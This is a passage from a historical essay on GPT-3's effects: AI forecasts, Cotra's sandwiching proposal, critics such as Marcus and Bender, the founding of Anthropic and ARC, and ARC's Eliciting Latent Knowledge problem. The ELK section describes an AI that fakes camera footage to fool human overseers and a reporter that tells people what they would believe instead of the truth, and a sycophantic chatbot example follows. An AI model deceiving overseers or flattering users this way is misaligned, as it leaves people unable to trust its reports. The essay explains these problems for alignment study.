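The forecast moved about 18 years closer during the months in which GPT-3 appeared, but only about 20 people were forecasting at the start, so a few newcomers could have shifted the result. By October 2021 nearly all of the change had disappeared. One forecaster guessed that people had lost confidence because no GPT-4 had followed. At most, GPT-3 had a strong effect on this small group that wore off within about a year. The forecast later moved closer again as the models of 2022 and then ChatGPT came out, and that change lasted.

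Forecasters in a 2020 LessWrong thread were split in the same way the field had been in 2019. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, their combined median for artificial general intelligence was 2047, but the most likely date was 2033. Those who thought larger successors to GPT-3 would be enough, perhaps with some improvements, expected it between 2023 and 2033, while those who thought it would need a new approach expected it between 2035 and 2060.

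### Something to experiment on

GPT-3 had a clearer effect on what safety researchers studied. One commenter on Jones's post complained that a lot of safety work "increasingly looks like it'd help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe" and did little for the systems companies were building.

Cotra proposed a remedy in a March 2021 essay called *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. GPT-3 had trained on a great deal of medical writing and could probably give better health advice than many people, even if by default it repeated the bad advice found online. The problem was how to get the model to give the better advice it might be capable of. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could outperform the people supervising it at a particular task, even if experts could still do better.

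She suggested an experiment that she called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. People who know little about medicine would train the model to give medical advice, using any tools that might help, including other models. Doctors who had taken no part in the training would then judge the advice. If it was as good as the advice from a model trained by doctors, the non-experts' method would have worked. Researchers could therefore test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, a question they had mostly been limited to arguing about. The agents in CHAI's simulated kitchen were unsuitable for this test because they knew nothing about cooking that their designers didn't.

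That summer, OpenAI found evidence that models could do better than they did by default. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. The model was able to write the better code, but it continued the text in the style it had been given. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size.

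Cotra's proposal had weaknesses, several of which she discussed herself. Companies might do much of this work anyway because they wanted useful products. Success would make models more valuable and could speed up their development. A method that worked on GPT-3 might also fail on a later system that, unlike GPT-3, tried to mislead people.

Open Philanthropy followed in October 2021 by requesting proposals for alignment research that used deep learning, the training of large neural networks. It asked for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. The field's largest funder was now asking for experiments on the kind of model OpenAI had built, a change from the game-playing agents of 2019. GPT-3 was the main example in the essay that made the case for these experiments.

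Some safety researchers saw no reason to change course. In a comment on Jones's post, one listed reasons why somebody might accept GPT-3 as important and still work on other kinds of AI. They might think nobody could make such systems safe, and so prefer to prepare for the possibility that AI would take longer and be built differently. Retraining could also take years away from productive work, and in mid-2020 there were few well-defined projects to join. Others had already expected something like GPT-3. In a 2021 argument with Yudkowsky about which of them had better predicted AI progress, Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He admitted this was hard to judge, since neither had written down a prediction beforehand.

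### The doubters

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the best-known criticism of GPT-3's reasoning in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their tests. In one test, a thirsty person accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but not how the world works. They thought more data would make its text more convincing but no more trustworthy.

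Such failures are hard to interpret. A strange answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the prompt reads like the start of a story in which someone dies. Gwern argued in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that a good answer proves a model has the knowledge, but a bad answer doesn't prove it lacks it. This is a fair reply, though it is little help to anyone who needs a reliable answer the first time. Cotra wanted researchers to work on this problem.

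Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the more basic objection that language models learn patterns in text without learning what the words mean. In a prize-winning 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper was about problems that exist whether or not models understand language. Large models use a lot of energy, their training text is too large for anyone to check properly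 and overrepresents some groups' views, and readers tend to assume that fluent text has a mind behind it.

Nostalgebraist also remained a sceptic and made testable predictions. *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities.

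Most of these objections about ability no longer apply to later models. Language models can now answer questions like the one about grape juice, and they prove new theorems with proofs that a computer can check, so their reasoning can be correct and not just plausible. The sceptics were partly right about the method, since developers did more than make GPT-3 larger. They also train models with human feedback and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Test scores cannot settle whether the models understand in Bender's sense, but many people took her argument to mean that a system trained on text would fail at tasks that need understanding, and that prediction has turned out to be wrong. Better reasoning does not resolve the complaints about energy use, unexamined training text and confident falsehoods, which still stand.

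### Was there a public shock?

A public capability shock is an AI advance that sharply raises the attention of the general public and governments. GPT-3 did receive newspaper coverage. Mind Matters (2020) quoted a 20 July headline from *The Independent* that described GPT-3 as a "mind-blowing" tool that could design websites and prescribe medicine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still made very silly mistakes. In September *The Guardian* ran an opinion piece that its editors assembled from GPT-3's output, and *The New York Times* published a long article in November. The dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, which led to Gebru losing her job at Google in December, also drew wide coverage.

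People who worked in technology paid closer attention. Jones's post reached the technology news site Slashdot on 28 July. A day later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a double-length podcast episode, *16 Minutes on the News #37* (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), which explained why GPT-3 was attracting attention. Safety organizations found many of their staff and donors among people in technology, so GPT-3 could affect these organizations without being widely known to the public.

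Most people could not try GPT-3, because OpenAI approved users individually and kept a waiting list until November 2021. Even after that, it was mainly a service for programmers, who paid by the amount of text and had to learn how to phrase a prompt. The public was more likely to encounter it inside another company's product. OpenAI counted about 300 such products in March 2021.

Many researchers were not persuaded either. In May 2022 Gwern still described scaling as a minority view that most neural network specialists ignored or disliked, although Google and DeepMind had begun building very large models by then. Gwern also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

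OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free and worked like any messaging app, and it had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million by the end of January. The model behind it was an improved descendant of GPT-3, and OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for most of the year. Gwern later wrote that failing to foresee this was the most important mistake in those predictions, and compared the launch to Sputnik. Google reacted by merging its two AI laboratories and having them build a competitor. Jones had expected GPT-3 to provoke a similar reaction two and a half years earlier.

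## Why did a group leave OpenAI to found Anthropic?

Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI within months of its release. Dario Amodei, who had led the research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they started Anthropic early in 2021. Fortune (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders as its founders. The other five were Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on scaling laws; Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; Chris Olah, a specialist in interpretability; and Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director.

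The founders say they left because they had their own idea of how to build powerful AI safely. Reporters who have talked to people on both sides describe years of quarrels over power, credit and trust. Good evidence supports both accounts, though most of it became public in 2023 or later, when the two companies were already rivals.

### The founders' account

Amodei briefly explained the departure in a July 2023 interview, printed in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models keep getting better, almost without limit, as developers put more compute into them. The second was that scaling was not enough, because more compute does not set a model's values. The group's members also trusted each other and wanted to work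 together.

Neither belief was unusual by itself. MIRI had worried about the aims of AI systems for years, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed in scaling and stayed. But someone who holds both beliefs has a reason to build the largest models and do safety research on them, which requires a well-funded laboratory.

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded in late 2024, its seven founders recall that the scaling research at OpenAI began inside the safety team Amodei had started there. They pursued it partly because they thought people would take safety more seriously if someone could show where AI was heading.

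The other reason was RLHF, which works poorly if the model cannot write sensible answers, because the people comparing them have no good ones to choose. One founder says the models "weren't smart enough" and calls this the whole reason for making them larger. The group also hoped that language models would pick up a lot of unstated knowledge about what people want. Many people at the time feared that a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with people.

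Anthropic sells large models, so its founders have an interest in describing scaling as safety work, but some of the evidence is older than the company. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, and in 2019 he told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about values. The safety motive therefore looks genuine, but it can't have been OpenAI's only reason for building GPT-3. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, wanted to raise its profile.

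The founders also say that none of them wanted to start a company but felt a duty to do it. One recalls that with GPT-3 and the scaling laws, "we could see it in front of us in 2020". This founder thought that if they did not act together soon, they would reach a point of no return and lose the ability to influence how the industry developed. People rarely attribute their own decisions to ambition, so the talk of duty is weak evidence of the founders' motives. The date is more interesting because it suggests that GPT-3 influenced the timing.

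### Did GPT-3 persuade them?

Amodei has given several dates for when he came to believe in scaling, all of them before GPT-3. In the *Lex Fridman Podcast*'s *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he traces the belief to his work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014. He was new to the field and tried larger neural networks, more data and longer training, each of which helped. At first he thought this might be peculiar to speech recognition, and he says he became convinced that it applied to language when he saw the results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He puts that in 2017, although OpenAI did not publish GPT-1 until June 2018.

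In *Improving AI*, a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei chose a later turning point, GPT-2 in 2019 (Amodei and Midha, 2023). Researchers gave the model five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth in English. Its translation of the sixth was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. Although some people saw only a bad translator, Amodei thought the model had inferred the task from the examples, and he could think of no reason why a larger one would not do it better.

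These dates are compatible if Amodei suspected it in 2014, believed it was true of language by 2018 and felt sure in 2019. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was providing, when a few dozen chips counted as a large experiment and many of his colleagues doubted that the plan would work. He would probably not have proposed this unless he was already fairly confident, so for him GPT-3 confirmed an existing belief.

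GPT-3 did surprise Amodei in one way. Most people thought that language models could not reason at all, but it could write simple Python programs, including some that were unlikely to exist anywhere on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. OpenAI had made no effort to teach it this, and Amodei guesses that Python made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the text they had collected from the web. He reasoned that a model deliberately trained on more code should do much better. OpenAI trained such a model, Codex, the following year, after he had left.

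GPT-3 may have changed other founders' minds more than his. The founder in charge of Anthropic's compute remembers doubting at first that AI would move so fast and changing his mind over time, but doesn't say when. The project also brought the group together. They describe themselves at OpenAI as "the blob of people that were making things work", first on GPT-2, then on scaling laws and GPT-3. By the end of 2020 they had had a long run of successes together and could point investors to the most capable language model in the world. When Anthropic announced its first investment, it listed GPT-3 first among the team's earlier research. Without that record, even founders who had believed in scaling for years would have found it harder to raise money.

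### Quarrels over control and credit

The fullest account of the conflict comes from Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026), in a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the Greek newspaper *To Vima*. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Their account begins in early 2016, in a San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé and later husband, who ran Open Philanthropy. Brockman, a frequent visitor, argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be better to tell the government first. Brockman came to see this disagreement as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

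Amodei joined OpenAI in the middle of that year. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic, and Amodei thought OpenAI handled this with needless cruelty. That autumn an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. Brockman has since said that he was not serious.

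Musk left in early 2018 and Sam Altman took over. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two that they could fire him if he did a bad job, which seemed to Amodei to conflict with the promise.

The quarrel soon extended to the language models. Brockman wanted to work on them, and Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off the project. Daniela Amodei, who was leading it with Alec Radford, the researcher behind GPT-1, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Altman and Brockman backed down. Whoever controlled the project would have a large say in what OpenAI built next, so more was at stake than personal relations.

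There were also arguments about recognition. In 2018, Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Amodei became vice president of research, Altman wrote to the board in November 2019 that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he did not believe in. Putting these terms in writing suggests that relations among the executives were strained.

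A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela called the executive into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis began to shout at him. Altman remembers this differently and says he accused them only of "political behavior".

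In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review each other's work in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she replied at length, point by point. Brockman at one point offered to withdraw his review. OpenAI published GPT-3 two months later, so relations among its leaders had broken down before the model could have affected them much.

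Near the end of the year, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither demand was about safety research or the release of models, although he may have thought he needed more authority to protect either. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company builds and sells products and expects the benefits to spread that way, while a "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

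These accounts need some caution because employees of both companies had good reason to remember the past in a flattering way. By the time Hagey and Jin published their article, Amodei had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff, the companies were competing for military work, and both were preparing to go public. The 2019 email to the board is better evidence because Altman wrote it at the time.

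One of the founders in *Building Anthropic* says they left OpenAI because they trusted Dario and Daniela Amodei. This founder had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety, and they did not want to leave even when it no longer felt like such a good fit. A feud between executives does not fully explain why so many people went with Dario. Shared beliefs about AI do not explain why they had to leave, since OpenAI was both scaling its models and doing safety research on them.

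*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), connects the two explanations. In her account, Altman tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and they discovered too late that he had misled them. Hao writes that Amodei thought AI could devastate civilization, so he saw dishonesty in the person running OpenAI as a danger to everyone, though he might have tolerated it in the head of an ordinary technology company. This is plausible, and it would explain why the founders talk so much about trust. It also makes their motives almost impossible to separate, since anyone who thinks a dishonest leader of an AI company endangers everyone can sincerely describe a quarrel with the boss as a safety problem.

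### The Microsoft deal and the sale of GPT-3

Early news reports gave a simpler reason. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2021 that the split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Many people concluded that the group had left in protest against commercialization.

Amodei told Fridman it was false that the group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, and also untrue that they objected to commercialization. He pointed out that they had built the model OpenAI sold and that he had been involved in selling it. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things cautiously, honestly and in a way people could trust. In the same answer, he acknowledged that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal.

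Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described part of that discussion in *The New Yorker* in 2026, using notes that Amodei kept at the time. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main passages. The argument was about a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The promise was meant to avoid a race in which both sides cut corners. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, with protecting this promise at the top, and Altman agreed.

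In June 2019, as OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. OpenAI could then no longer be sure of joining forces with a safer rival, whatever its charter said. Amodei felt this betrayed 80 percent of the charter. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

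If the notes are accurate, they fit Amodei's denial quite well. He had no reason to oppose the Microsoft deal itself, since he had helped persuade Bill Gates to support the investment and it provided the computers for GPT-3. He objected to one of the deal's terms and to how Altman had behaved. The deal did a lot of damage to trust, but it is wrong to say simply that the group left over Microsoft.

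Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board, objected separately to its plan for taking outside investment. OpenAI was setting up a company controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' profits. Mowshowitz quotes Farrow and Marantz as reporting that Karnofsky thought the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and that notes from the time show him voting against it. The official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

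There is less evidence that the sale of GPT-3 caused the break. Dario Amodei had argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as it could but delay releasing the result to give itself time to make the model safe. OpenAI opened its paid service to selected users in June 2020, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, so it cannot have had much time for that. But the people who later left were helping with the product. Daniela Amodei had managed "trust and safety" teams, which deal with fraud and abuse, at the payments company Stripe. She recalls asking her colleagues after GPT-3 whether they had heard of trust and safety. This suggests that OpenAI had given little thought to everyday misuse before it had a product to sell.

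Hao adds that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began as safety projects and later brought OpenAI its commercial success. Many people who worried about AI came to feel that Altman was turning their work against its purpose. This describes their discontent better than a dislike of commerce does, since Anthropic also sells its models.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put many of these people's disagreements before a jury in the spring of 2026, but the testimony about Anthropic's founders was brief and had little to do with their departure. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the researcher Joshua Achiam testified about an argument in which he called Musk's rushed timeline for AI reckless and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on it, engraved with advice to keep being one "for safety". The gift suggests that Amodei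 admired people who spoke up about safety, but it does not explain why he left.

Musk's lawyer also read Altman a list of people who had called him a liar or a schemer. Both Amodeis were on it, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*. Altman answered that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the jury was ruling on Musk's claims and did not have to decide who was right in 2020.

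### Why they chose a company

The group could have started a nonprofit for safety research, as Paul Christiano did after leaving OpenAI at about the same time. The founder who had been reluctant to leave argued for this for a long time and doubted that another AI laboratory would be good for the world. This doubt was reasonable, because each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Critics still accuse Anthropic of speeding up the AI race.

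The main argument against leaving was the amount of money a new company would need. Midha remembers a call with Amodei and Brown around late 2020 in which he asked what they needed to get started. Amodei said "like $500", meaning $500 million. Midha assumed he meant $500,000, which he thought he could find.

That was more than 80 times what MIRI spent in 2019. The scaling laws help explain the amount. If ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 11 percent, anyone who wants to study the most capable models has to keep multiplying their spending. Few donors could pay for that, but investors might if they could expect a return. OpenAI had come to the same conclusion in 2019. The reluctant founder eventually agreed, and attributes the change of mind to being honest about what these constraints meant for their aims.

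The founders had a second argument, about influence, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". If a company adopts a safer practice and still does well, researchers may prefer to work there and customers may prefer to buy from it, so its rivals have a reason to copy the practice. Amodei told Fridman that this changes people's behaviour far more than arguing with your boss does. His example is interpretability. Anthropic had a team working on it from the start, with no commercial use for the results, and other companies later set up their own teams. Another founder adds that if people who care about safety insist on staying pure, they leave the decisions to people who care less.

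This strategy only works if Anthropic stays close to the front of the field. A laboratory that falls behind has little influence, so Anthropic needs to train bigger models, raise more money and sell more products, and its rivals can copy those things as easily as its safety research. The founders accept that this bet could go wrong. Their examples of successful copying come from Anthropic itself, and some of the companies that copied it would probably have done the work anyway as their models improved.

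Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary corporation have to act mainly for its shareholders, but Anthropic's must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

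Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can give up some profit for the sake of safety without breaking their duty to shareholders. They don't have to, and only shareholders can sue if the directors strike the balance badly. In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a further check. Its members own no shares in the company but can choose some of its directors. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which makes it less plausible that they founded the company for the money but doesn't reduce its need for revenue.

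### The first two investment rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced its first investment round on 28 May 2021, about five months after the group left OpenAI. The second followed in April 2022.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Date announced | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Others named | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

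Tallinn and Moskovitz were already two of the largest donors to AI safety, so part of the first round came from people who had funded this kind of research for years and were now buying shares. Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an exception. Investors like these were probably more patient than a typical venture capital firm would have been. Amodei said at the time that he expected the company to focus on research in the near term, and it released no product for almost two years.

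About $500 million of the $580 million second round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its associates. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, Singh was its head of engineering, and Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. Anthropic then had around 40 staff and planned to spend the money on large-scale experiments. The two rounds together raised $704 million, more than the sum that had startled Midha.

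FTX collapsed seven months later, and a court eventually sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse made any grants that FTX had promised but not yet paid worthless, but Anthropic had already received its money and could carry on. The bankruptcy administrators took over FTX's shares in Anthropic and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

### What Anthropic published before ChatGPT

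Some of Anthropic's first research was on interpretability. In December 2021 its researchers published a mathematical analysis of very small transformers, with no more than two layers. They were looking for circuits, which are groups of parameters that together do a recognizable job. They studied attention heads, which collect information at each token from earlier tokens that might help predict the next token.

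The most useful circuit they found lets a model continue a pattern it has seen before. Suppose that the name "Zelda Quill" appears early in a story and the model has now reached "Zelda" again:

1. When the model first read "Quill", a head in the first layer attached a note to it, in effect, that the previous token was "Zelda".
2. At the second "Zelda", a head in the second layer searches the earlier text for a token with that note.
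3. It finds "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The researchers called the second of these an induction head. It doesn't depend on having learned the name, so it works even for names that never occurred in training. This made it a promising explanation for part of few-shot learning. In March 2022 they reported that models form induction heads during a short period early in training, and that the models become much better at using earlier text in the same period. In small models, removing the heads made this ability much worse, and a design change that helped the heads form caused the improvement to happen earlier. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time, so it remained uncertain how much of GPT-3's few-shot learning worked this way.

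The other main subject was training models to be "helpful and harmless". In the first attempt, also in December 2021, the researchers put a long series of sample conversations with a polite and honest assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same manner. This took very few resources and worked fairly well, so the researchers could use it as a baseline for better methods.

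In April 2022 Anthropic published results from training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People chatted with a model about whatever they liked and chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and marked which reply was worse. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, since a model can be harmless by refusing to answer anything. Small models did worse on standard tests after this training, but larger ones, up to 52 billion parameters, did as well or slightly better. Developers of large models could therefore make them better behaved without making them less capable. Anthropic also released the comparisons so that other laboratories could use them.

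OpenAI had published InstructGPT, its own application of RLHF to GPT-3, three months earlier. The research that Amodei's team had begun therefore continued at OpenAI after the split, while Anthropic pursued it with similar methods. As a result, two laboratories were now checking whether RLHF worked.

Anthropic's researchers also wrote that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger, but new abilities can appear suddenly. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of their examples. Anthropic said this showed the need to study safety on large models. The argument is sound, because nobody can examine an ability in a model too small to have it. The conclusion also suited Anthropic's interests, since the company had just raised $580 million to build large models.

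In early November 2022, Anthropic reported a first trial of sandwiching, an experiment Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. Volunteers answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, and they did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. This was an easy version of the problem because the questions all had known answers.

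The founders recall Kaplan saying, near the company's start, that they would write a constitution for a language model and that this would change all of its behaviour. The idea sounded crazy to at least one of them. In the method they eventually called constitutional AI, a model compares its own answers with a short list of written principles, and developers use its judgments in place of many of the human ratings that RLHF requires. Anthropic did not publish the method until mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

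## Why did Paul Christiano start the Alignment Research Center?

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, within weeks of the group that founded Anthropic. He had led the language model alignment team, which applied RLHF to OpenAI's models. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on 27 April that he was working full-time on a new non-profit, usually called ARC. He was its only member at the time, but he wanted to build a small team to work on theory, and thought there was a good chance its ideas would greatly improve alignment within a few years.

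### His reasons for leaving

A few days later, Christiano held an AMA ("ask me anything") on an online forum, where he said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to such work at some point. He would probably have done so sooner, but Geoffrey Irving, with whom he had developed the idea of AI debate, had left OpenAI, and Christiano had to manage the alignment team.

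He also said it was not a complete coincidence that he left around the same time as others. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain by talking to people elsewhere. The departures had already led to a reorganization of safety work, so it felt like a good time to hand over his team, though he said this might be a rationalization.

Christiano gave TIME similar reasons in 2023. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can learn from data, and he thought he was best at theory. He had spent four years on experiments because hardly anyone was doing them for alignment and he could help get that work started. Colleagues leaving for Anthropic affected the timing. He had also thought a little about policy, since he expected AI companies would need outside pressure from people not seen as "lab partisans".

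Christiano told readers in 2021 that OpenAI still seemed a good place to do applied alignment work. Someone who had left in protest would be less likely to say that, though he had some reason to be polite about his former employer in public. His old team continued under Jan Leike and published InstructGPT a year later.

GPT-3 is not among the reasons in any of these accounts. It came up in the question-and-answer session only when a reader asked about scaling. Christiano replied that GPT-3's loss was still falling smoothly, so the model was mostly still learning real patterns in language. He expected the unpredictable part of text to make up most of the loss long before models were a billion times larger, and thought developers would find a smarter method by then. He defined transformative AI as AI that doubles the world economy in four years. His median date for it was 2065, with perhaps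 a 25 percent chance by 2040. He warned readers not to hold him to these numbers, but there is no sign in them that GPT-3 had alarmed him into leaving.

GPT-3 may have influenced Christiano indirectly. Its success helped Amodei's group leave and raise money, and he lost people he worked with when they left. GPT-3 also gave his old team a model worth aligning, which may have made it easier for him to leave the experiments to others. Either effect would have influenced when he left more than whether he left, because he already planned to return to theory.

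Christiano chose theoretical work because he was disappointed with amplification, a method he had worked on for years in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems. By 2021 he had concluded that it had limits, and that the worst problems would remain even if everything else about the method worked. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance of finding an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should align powerful AI. Most of his colleagues thought he was unlikely to succeed but were happy for him to try.

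### The diamond and the camera

ARC presented its first large piece of work in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The problem is usually called ELK. They explained it with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond:

1. An AI controls the vault's locks and other machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's recent footage and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI follows that plan.
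2. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, but people can look at the predicted footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe. The AI then searches for plans whose footage people would approve of.
3. Some of those plans are bad. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. The footage looks perfect in either case.
4. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, although nothing on the screen gives it away.
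5. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
6. They train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, which ARC called the direct translator, looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a thief's bag, while the predictor might store what is at each point in space. The translator would find the point where the diamond is and report whether that point is in the vault or the bag. The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

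People judge the simple cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, and gradient descent doesn't favor the honest one. If the people who label the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies those mistakes. Once the AI finds a way to fake the camera footage that no person would notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

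Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies this to a chatbot that has learned to say whatever the user is likely to believe. When the user asks for a superintelligent insight, it replies that the user's political opponents cause all problems, and the user is delighted.

### Looking for a method that cannot fail

ARC's researchers treated the problem as a game between two players. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible case, however unlikely, in which that method would produce the human simulator. The table shows three rounds from the original report and a fourth from ARC's *ELK prize results*, which discusses ideas from a contest ARC held for outsiders in early 2022.

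| The builder's proposal | Why it might help | How the breaker defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened | The training data now include tampering that an observer would miss | The reporter imitates an extremely careful person who checks every trick people could think of, and misses tricks that depend on physics nobody knows |
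| AI assistants help people learn more science before they label anything | People can recognize more kinds of tampering | Gradient descent may discover facts much more cheaply than science does, so people never catch up |
| People adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the footage | They would then know what the predictor knows | That picture may have nothing in it that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief" |
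| Developers reward reporters whose answers vary more | The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same | The reporter adds random variation to its answers |

Requiring a method to work even in the worst case is a severe standard, since ordinary engineers would accept one that usually works. Christiano and colleagues defended this standard by arguing that a method that depends on people catching an AI's tricks could stop working soon after the AI becomes more capable than they are, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because a researcher can test an idea against a simple imaginary example in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment.

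The problem only makes sense for large learned models. If programmers had written the predictor by hand, they would know which variable recorded the diamond's position and could read it. They cannot read a trained model's parameters this way. The model must also capture more about the world than its developers know, or they would have nothing to learn from it, and it must predict people's beliefs well enough for the human simulator to be a threat.

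In a large enough model, the human simulator may also be easier to learn than the honest translator. Translation could become more complicated as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed and less like ours, while imitating a person gets no harder. ARC had at first found it plausible that training would favour honesty because translation is straightforward.

ARC said it wanted strategies that work "no matter how far we scale up our models", which is an extreme form of prosaic alignment. Researchers had already described problems similar to ELK for about ten years, so the idea did not originate with GPT-3. But GPT-3 made the problem less hypothetical, as in Cotra's example of the model's medical advice.

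### What became of the problem

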